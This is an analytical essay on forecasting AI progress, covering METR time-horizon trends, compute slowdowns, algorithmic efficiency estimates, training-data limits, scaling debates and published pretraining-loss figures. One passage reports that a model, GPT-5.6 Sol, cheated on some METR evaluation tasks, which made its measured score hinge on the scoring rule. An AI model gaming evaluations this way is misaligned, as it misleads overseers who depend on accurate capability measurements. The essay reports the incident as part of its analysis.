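To see what a slowdown might look like, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. They extended this to 2030 using the company's own spending projections, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that compute per dollar of chips would keep rising at its historical rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028, then more slowly.

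On the old trend, models would reach 50% reliability in 2029 on tasks that take a person a month. On OpenAI's projected path, they would reach that level in 2033, and they would reach 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend.

A simpler calculation gives similar dates for 50% reliability. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and a working month of 167 hours is a little over six doublings from there. Models would reach it in early 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, and in late 2032 if each takes fourteen.

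Harder milestones are delayed longer because every doubling of task length after 2028 takes more time, and these delays add up. Milestones that models reach before then hardly move. Models manage shorter tasks at 80% reliability than at 50%, so reaching a given task length at 80% requires more doublings after the slowdown begins and is delayed longer. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays further. When Whitfill and colleagues used the bent line, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

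### If researchers matter as well as chips

The assumption that only compute drives research is the easiest to question, since somebody has to think of the experiments. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also consider a version in which research depends on experimental compute and labour together. They replace E in the second equation with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the amount of research labour and α is its weight. The growth of the time horizon becomes:

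growth of Y = γ × [(1 + (λ/β)(1 − α)) × g + (λ/β) × α × growth of L]

Suppose λ/β is 1, compute and labour have equal weights (α = 0.5), and both have been growing at rate g. The bracket is then 1.5g + 0.5g, or 2g. The table shows how the pace changes when compute growth halves.

| Growth of compute | Growth of labour | Value of the bracket | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | g | 2g | 100% |
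| 0.5g | 0.5g | g | 50% |
| 0.5g | g | 1.25g | 62.5% |
| 0.5g | 2.5g | 2g | 100% |
| 0.5g | 4g | 2.75g | 137.5% |

If a company cuts its hiring along with its chip purchases, progress still falls to 50% of its former pace. If labour keeps growing at its old rate, progress falls to 62.5%. If labour growth quadruples, progress speeds up even though compute growth has slowed.

In reality, labour has grown much more slowly than compute. Using estimates for OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues put λ/β at about 0.95, the weight of labour in research at 0.67 and staff growth at 1.6x a year. With these numbers, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. The result changes little despite labour's large weight, because staff grew so slowly that they contributed only a small part of the earlier growth.

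At those values, labour would have to grow at least fivefold a year to make up the whole loss. No company can hire that fast for long, so the extra labour would have to come from AI systems, if they can supply it. The formula also assumes that labour can always substitute for compute at some rate. If progress has to wait for the results of large experiments, adding researchers will achieve less than the formula predicts.

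Alternatively, algorithms might keep improving at the old pace even if compute growth slowed. With λ/β near 1, larger training runs directly account for about half of the growth in effective compute, so halving compute growth would slow the growth of the time horizon by only about a quarter. The slowdown in these examples ranges from a quarter to a half, depending mostly on what drives algorithmic progress.

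### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

All these calculations assume steady growth through 2025, but later analyses found that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI rebuilt its capabilities index for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted the record scores with two straight lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was on April 8, 2024. Scores rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3x to 3.1x, and the break could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smoothly accelerating curve, so the change may have been more gradual.

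Growth in the time horizon also sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. On both the old and new sets, the doubling time is shorter when the trend is measured from a later year.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set |
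|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row relies on the old estimates for those.

According to the equations, the growth in time horizon since 2024 would have required a large jump in compute. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If that relation had continued, research compute would have had to grow 10- to 17-fold a year to match the growth in time horizon since 2024. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's total capacity, counted in H100-equivalent chips, grew only about fourfold a year over 2024 and 2025.

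Comparing individual models also shows how much capabilities can improve without more training compute. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about five minutes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 42 minutes, about eight times as long, and took 4.9e24 FLOP to train, less than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. This is consistent with the second equation, because OpenAI's experiments in between used a great deal of compute, but those experiments seem to have produced much larger gains than the earlier trend would suggest.

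### How much of the speed-up is real

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR had also measured human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend less than they affect any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for failed attempts and for uncertainty in these estimates. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the estimates could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder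 tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time.

The scale could exaggerate the speed-up. In 2023 and 2024 the best models passed through most of the range from two to 30 minutes, where Fithian found little difference in difficulty, so rapid growth in those years may have taken relatively little improvement. But the rapid growth continued beyond 30 minutes. On the enlarged set, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025, and its Claude Opus 4.5 reached five hours and 20 minutes nine months later, which is a doubling about every 113 days. The capabilities index, which doesn't use human completion times, also shows an acceleration.

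Results from 2026 are harder to interpret because models can now do most of the tasks. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By February, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But that result alone can't rule out the older, slower trend of doubling every seven months. Starting from GPT-5's revised estimate, that trend would have given nearly seven hours by then, which is within the measurement's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

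By the summer, a model's measured time horizon could depend heavily on a single scoring rule. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

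METR responded with a harder set of tests in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that progress on automatically scored tasks remains exponential, but that models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even on such work, the best recent models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

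The gap is also large in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The acceleration on well-defined tasks is hard to dismiss, but there is much less evidence of a similar acceleration on other work.

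### Reinforcement learning or AI researchers

The timing suggests that reinforcement learning, which developers began to use on a large scale with the reasoning models of 2024, may have sped up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

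The fourth measure, which uses the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. One would expect this result if reinforcement learning caused the speed-up elsewhere, but WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. Developers also let models reason for longer during the same months, so the data can't separate the effects of training and extra inference compute.

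The analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, larger pretraining runs can't explain the gains from one model to the next.

Reinforcement learning would also explain how capabilities grew faster than compute, since developers started with so little of it that they could multiply it without spending much more. Whitfill and colleagues' equations treat research compute as a single total, so they don't capture the effect of a small part growing much faster than the whole. As Ord argues, that part cannot keep growing so much faster for long.

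On this account, the time horizon should eventually go back to growing with compute roughly as it did before, but from a higher level. Two years of doubling every 89 days would add about four and a half more doublings than two years at the old rate, and those extra doublings would take nearly two and a half years at the old rate. The forecast dates for one-month tasks would then be too late by about that much, even if Whitfill and colleagues were right about how a slowdown affects the pace.

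A newer speed-up at Anthropic may have a different cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI itself was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). The interval for that estimate runs from about 1.3x to 3x (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On one index of benchmark scores, progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, but METR had no decisive evidence of the cause (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that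 METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is.

In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned this explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running notes. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist found that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models kept improving at their earlier rate that year, then began improving about twice as fast in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, by a similar factor, rather than the frontier as a whole speeding up twice and reaching four times its original rate. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to help from AI agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

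The similar size of the two speed-ups supports this reading. The dates fit less well, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its trend changed. The company may have used little reinforcement learning at first, but it has not published the compute figures that would show whether it did. Both explanations could be partly right.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about a slowdown in compute. If the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, progress will again depend heavily on growth in total compute once reinforcement learning can no longer be scaled up cheaply. If AI systems already do much of the research, research labour is growing far faster than staff numbers, and the loss from slower growth in compute would be smaller than the 45% that Whitfill and colleagues calculated, provided that a shortage of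 experiments doesn't hold the research back. Anthropic's future results should help to tell the two explanations apart. A one-time change in training would leave the company's new rate of progress roughly constant, while AI systems that get better at research with every model should keep raising it. So far nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line on each side of the break, but the data after it are sparse and noisy.

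## Algorithms, data and new ideas as other inputs

A shortage of chips would matter less if developers could make up for it with better methods and data. Suppose a developer performed the same number of operations every year for ten years. If its efficiency doubled every 16 months, one of the slower historical estimates, it would achieve as much as it would in about 346 years at its starting efficiency. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to argue that steady progress has always needed repeated efficiency gains as well as more hardware. Whether those gains would continue on a fixed stock of chips depends on where they come from.

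### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers infer it from how much less compute newer methods need for the same performance.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law, with an added term for time, to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

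Later estimates mostly use benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a single capability scale and assumes that:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models that share a training recipe but differ in compute gives k = 0.168, and among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. For compute alone to produce the same rise, its natural logarithm would have to grow by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, a year, which means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6. Algorithmic efficiency therefore improved about sixfold a year.

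A simpler method is to track the smallest training run that reaches a fixed score and measure how fast it shrinks. Using this method, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found a median of about 16× a year. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. The 60× in the title comes from weighting the score levels by the author's judgement.

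Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) compares most of these estimates and gives a best guess of 10x a year. Running a finished model is also becoming more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about 3x of that. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, relying mainly on one for inference, and arrives at 2.5x.

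| Source | What became more efficient | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3x | 1.5x to 64x, with updated data |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3.5x | 2x to 37x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Mostly pretraining | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
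| Tadepalli | Mainly inference | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x |

The ranges are so wide partly because there is little data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before a long trend can form. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone gives an annual efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

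The statistical models also depend on assumptions that are probably wrong. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. But the developers with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, in which case the estimated effect of one can include part of the effect of the other. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than their estimate. Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI comparison, calls this potentially devastating for his own result. He still thinks severalfold gains each year are likely, because different methods all support that conclusion.

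### Gains that grow with compute

Most of these estimates assume that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, so a change that halves the compute for a small training run should also halve it for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by retraining old and new designs at a small scale.

They ran ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed. They began with a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced modern components with older ones, including the methods for encoding word order and for adjusting the parameters during training. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a factor of two difference in compute. If the separate gains multiplied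 together, a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that language models used before 2017, but the measured gain was only 7.9 times.

Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100x at this scale, even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test. The rate that Ho and colleagues found implies a gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023.

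A second experiment explained much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. Because the Transformer's exponent is larger, its lead widens as models grow. To match the Transformer's loss, the LSTM's compute must grow in proportion to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. Each time the Transformer gets ten times more compute, its compute advantage grows by a factor of 10^0.39, or about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9x to 29x as the reducible loss fell from 3.4 to 2.5.

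An improvement of this kind is called scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues identified another, Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between model size and data, which matters much more for large budgets than for small ones. At 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the extrapolated efficiency gain is 352x from the change from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7x from the correction, and 2.6x from everything else combined. The total is about 3,360x, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

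That extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. The 2023 budget is at least 10,000 times the compute used in any of the runs. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total to anywhere between 485x and about 36,000x. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned Transformers.

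But Gundlach and colleagues may have understated how common scale-dependence is. They counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a fixed gain of 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7x for a run of 1e22 FLOP, and the other estimates 20x for a run of 1e20 FLOP. Reinforcement learning may be scale-dependent too, because there is almost nothing to reward in training when a model almost never succeeds at a task.

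### If algorithmic progress is partly compute growth

Suppose a developer adopted mixture-of-experts Transformers once and afterwards only trained bigger ones. Its models' efficiency would appear to rise by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the lead over LSTMs widens with every larger run, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers would stay at 2x. Some of the algorithmic progress that researchers have recorded could likewise come from larger training runs, and would stop if the runs stopped growing.

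Estimates of progress on a fixed stock of chips would then be too high. Genewein and colleagues attribute a gain of 3x a year to algorithms, and at that rate effective compute would grow a thousandfold in just over six years without new hardware. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) reports a lower rate in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. With model size and data held constant, efficiency improved by about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take nearly 15 years.

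A shortage of compute could also make good ideas harder to recognise. A method that works well only at large scale may look unremarkable in a small trial, so researchers might abandon it before testing it at that scale. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described the opposite problem, in which many changes looked good in small runs but failed in large ones.

Data on released models fit the view that compute matters most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Over that period, shared improvements in algorithms had the same effect as 7.5 times more compute, while the compute used for the best-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold. Compute explained 80% to 90% of the frontier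 models' performance. Efficiency mattered far more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. However, the analysis assumes that compute has the same effect on every model, so it cannot show whether better algorithms made compute more effective.

There is also evidence that some gains need no increase in scale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores much higher on MMLU, an older test of the same kind. Epoch AI calculates that this corresponds to an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year. Some of this gain may come indirectly from larger models if OpenAI used their output as training data.

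History may also be a poor guide to what researchers would do with fewer chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate an extreme form of scale-dependence with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If training compute, T, stays fixed, raising the quality of the algorithms, A, increases capability only until A reaches T, and further improvements have no effect. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have the compute for them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as many academic laboratories already do. No leading developer has yet had to try this, so we don't know how much it would find.

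### Better data or better models

Researchers' measures of algorithmic efficiency usually include improvements in training data. In September 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment that separated the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite it as a sign that newer datasets could have a larger effect than their own work allowed for.

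For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published recipe for building a model and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, whose developers published their methods in detail. The earliest dataset was made up of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest was much larger and more carefully filtered. Patel and Han trained models using old recipes with new data and new recipes with old data, using between 1e17 and 1e19 FLOP. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

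At 1e19 FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times more compute (about 1.5x a year), and six years of better model recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times more (about 1.24x a year). The two gains partly overlapped. Going from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency by about 15x in total (1.57x a year), less than the 44x obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

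Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little, because they think its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable. Very large runs can become unstable, exhaust the chips' memory or take impossibly long, and much research has gone into solving these problems. An experiment at 1e19 FLOP cannot measure that benefit, since Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much. Large models may also benefit less from careful filtering because they have the capacity to absorb mediocre text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped small runs but made results worse once there was enough compute.

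Gundlach has a different objection to attributing most of the gain to data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 repeatedly on the same limited text, so a later model can beat it partly because it was trained on more text. He suspects that with equal amounts of text, better quality gave only a 2x to 4x gain over the period. The measured gain also depends on the test, because training on educational web pages especially helps models answer school-style questions.

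Better data still accounts for a large share of the fall in training costs in one rough breakdown. In early 2026 a program called nanochat could train a model to match GPT-2 for $73, about 600 times less than OpenAI's estimated cost in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) guesses that better data accounts for a factor of 8, cheaper hardware for 6, better learning algorithms for 5 and faster software for 2.5. The author chose these factors to multiply to 600 and did not measure them separately.

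If data has been the larger source of gains, progress may depend less on ever-larger training runs than the scale-dependent account suggests. Developers can improve a dataset without buying more chips, though they still need trial runs to find the best version. But the gains from filtering are limited because it only selects from existing text.

### How much human text is left

Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, after adjusting for quality. They expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

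Developers who train smaller models for longer will exhaust this stock much sooner. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7e28 FLOP, which is 54 times the compute of Grok 4 and about two and a half years of growth at 5x a year. At the ratio Microsoft AI used for MAI-Thinking-1, more than 850 tokens for each parameter in use, a run of about 6e26 FLOP would use up the stock.

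Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but that further repetition soon lost its value. At the Chinchilla ratio, four passes would support a model four times as large trained on four times as many tokens, which would take 16 times the compute. That would postpone the limit by less than two years at the current growth rate.

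### What the alternatives to human text cost in compute

Synthetic data is text that an AI model writes for another model to learn from. A common form is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. Figures like this overstate efficiency because they leave out the compute used to train the large model. Distillation is also better at reproducing existing abilities with less compute than at producing new ones.

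Generating the text also takes compute. Each token takes about a third as many operations per parameter to generate as to train on, so when both models are the same size, generating the data adds about a third to the compute used for training. If the generating model is ten times larger than the model being trained, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training. The total rises further if the developer discards most of the output and keeps only the best, which is often how developers make synthetic data good enough to use.

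Developers also pay doctors, programmers, mathematicians and others to write problems, solutions and corrections that do not exist on the public web. According to Epoch AI, the data supplier Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. Producing this expert data takes almost no compute, so it is the clearest substitute for chips among these inputs. But it is slow and expensive to produce, and its supply cannot grow several-fold each year as compute has.

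Some of the money goes into training environments for reinforcement learning. An environment gives the model a task, the tools to attempt it and an automatic way to score the result. For example, it might contain a faulty program and tests that a correct repair would pass. Developers can reuse an environment many times, but each attempt uses compute. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 50,000 tokens in an attempt, a billion attempts take 1e25 FLOP, or half of GPT-4's training compute.

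Developers can use compute to produce training data, either by generating synthetic data or by having models practice in environments. This makes the shortage of human text less serious for a company whose supply of chips is growing, but it helps much less if the company's supply has stopped.

### Whether scaling needs new ideas

Some researchers doubt that more compute and data will be enough. The usual reply is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation eventually win by a large margin. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat those that relied on human experts' strategic knowledge, and a similar pattern later appeared in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton predicts that building in human knowledge will continue to help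 at first but later limit progress.

In this essay, Sutton claims only that the winning method will be general and able to use more compute, though people often cite it in favour of scaling up language models. In a 2025 interview, he doubted that language models were that method. They learn by imitating what people have written, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

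Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in late 2025 that the field was returning to an age of research as training text ran short, though with much bigger computers. He described 2012 to 2020 as the previous age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies had a method that reliably gave better results at larger scale. He agreed that 100 times more scale would make a difference but doubted that it would transform everything. He expected existing methods to keep improving for some time and then stop without producing the kind of AI he was looking for, because models generalise much worse than people do.

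The amounts of data involved illustrate the gap he has in mind. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 150 million words. Microsoft AI trained its model on 30 trillion tokens, roughly 200,000 times as many.

Sara Hooker, who used to lead a research lab at the AI company Cohere, makes a more limited claim in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She argues that the link between training compute and performance is weakening, since newer small models often beat much larger old ones. She expects bigger gains from using compute at inference, shaping the training data and building systems that adapt as people use them.

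Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level AI and works instead on systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. One of his arguments is that if each token has a chance e of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens stays right with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. In 2025 he also said that scaling would produce systems with enormous memories but without the ability to invent solutions to new problems.

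### How the predictions have fared in 2026

LeCun's prediction about new problems has failed, at least in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

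The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. On his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Nobody had found these results before, so retrieval from a large memory cannot explain them.

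The argument from compounding errors has also held up poorly. It assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Reasoning models often detect a mistake and backtrack, and reinforcement learning rewards them when this leads to the right answer.

The plateau Sutskever expected has not arrived, although he gave no date for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, compared with 150 for GPT-5 about a year earlier. OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss shows improvement speeding up in 2026. Sutskever's point about generalisation is harder to dismiss. A computer or an expert can check answers in mathematics, and METR found models weaker on work that calls for judgement. Mathematical proofs also provide little evidence for or against LeCun's claim that language models will not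 learn to understand the physical world.

GPT-5 supports Hooker's view. It took less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model, because OpenAI put its effort into the later stages of training, using a smaller base model. Small models have also improved as quickly as Hooker describes. But she mostly compares new small models with old large ones. Among models of the same period, Mertens and colleagues found that compute still explained most of the lead at the frontier.

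None of this shows that scaling alone was enough. The models behind the proofs build on the reasoning models of 2024, and using reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason was both a new idea and a new use for compute. Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks the first reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer. Companies have not published enough about the 2026 models for outsiders to tell how much larger runs, better data and better methods each contributed.

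The example also suggests that ideas and compute depend on each other. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. It became worthwhile only after years of scaling produced models that sometimes reasoned correctly. Once it worked, developers used far more compute on reinforcement learning and on longer answers, so the new idea increased their demand for chips.

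## What the published training-loss records show

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published several years of pretraining-loss figures, which companies normally keep secret. OpenAI's models improved enormously between 2023 and 2025, but their loss barely changed. This suggests that the progress in those years did not come mainly from larger pretraining runs, which should have lowered the loss steadily. In 2026, the loss began to fall about seven times faster.

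### OpenAI's record

Pachocki released OpenAI's figures on November 22. He accepted that competitors would see where the company stood, because he wanted developers to share a measure they could base safety standards on. On a sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761. An unreleased model reached 0.732 the same month, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

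A loss of 0.99 corresponds to giving the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 37%, and a loss of 0.761 to about 47%. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can store it in less space by using fewer bits for likely continuations. If both models split the code sample into tokens in the same way, GPT-6.2 Astra could compress it into 23% less space than GPT-3.5.

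Pachocki also links loss to abilities. He writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Such links are easier to draw in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

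Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR fitted two connected straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times. At the new pace, the loss of OpenAI's released models would fall from 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the old pace.

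### Why scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown

Under the Chinchilla formula, compute growth of 5x a year removes about 22% of the remaining reducible loss annually, so the fall gets smaller each year. A reducible loss of 0.40 would fall by 0.088 in the first year, 0.069 in the second and 0.053 in the third. A straight-line decline would be better than the formula predicts, and OpenAI's line became steeper.

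The same law gives a rough idea of how much compute growth the two slopes would require:

growth in effective compute per year = e^(s / (0.154 × (L − E)))

Here s is the yearly fall in loss, L is the current loss, and E is the loss that no model can remove. The value of E for OpenAI's code is uncertain, so the table shows results for three possible values. The table uses a loss of 0.90 for the earlier period and 0.80 for 2026.

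| Assumed irreducible loss | Implied growth before February 2026 | Implied growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x a year | 8x a year |
| 0.5 | 1.4x a year | 29x a year |
| 0.6 | 1.6x a year | 158x a year |

These figures are only illustrative, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the exponent of 0.154 to older models and different text. But they suggest that the slow improvement before 2026 needs explaining as much as the fast improvement in 2026. Common estimates of growth in effective compute at the frontier start at around 10x a year, but OpenAI's loss before 2026 improved as if effective compute were growing less than 2x a year. The 2026 rate in the middle row is high but not absurd, because 5x growth in physical compute and Epoch AI's best guess of 10x for algorithms would together give 50x.

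The flat years may reflect the reuse of one base model. OpenAI reportedly built o1, o3 and the original GPT-5 on GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that the company's training loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A company that keeps reusing a base model will show little progress in pretraining, no matter how quickly its total compute grows.

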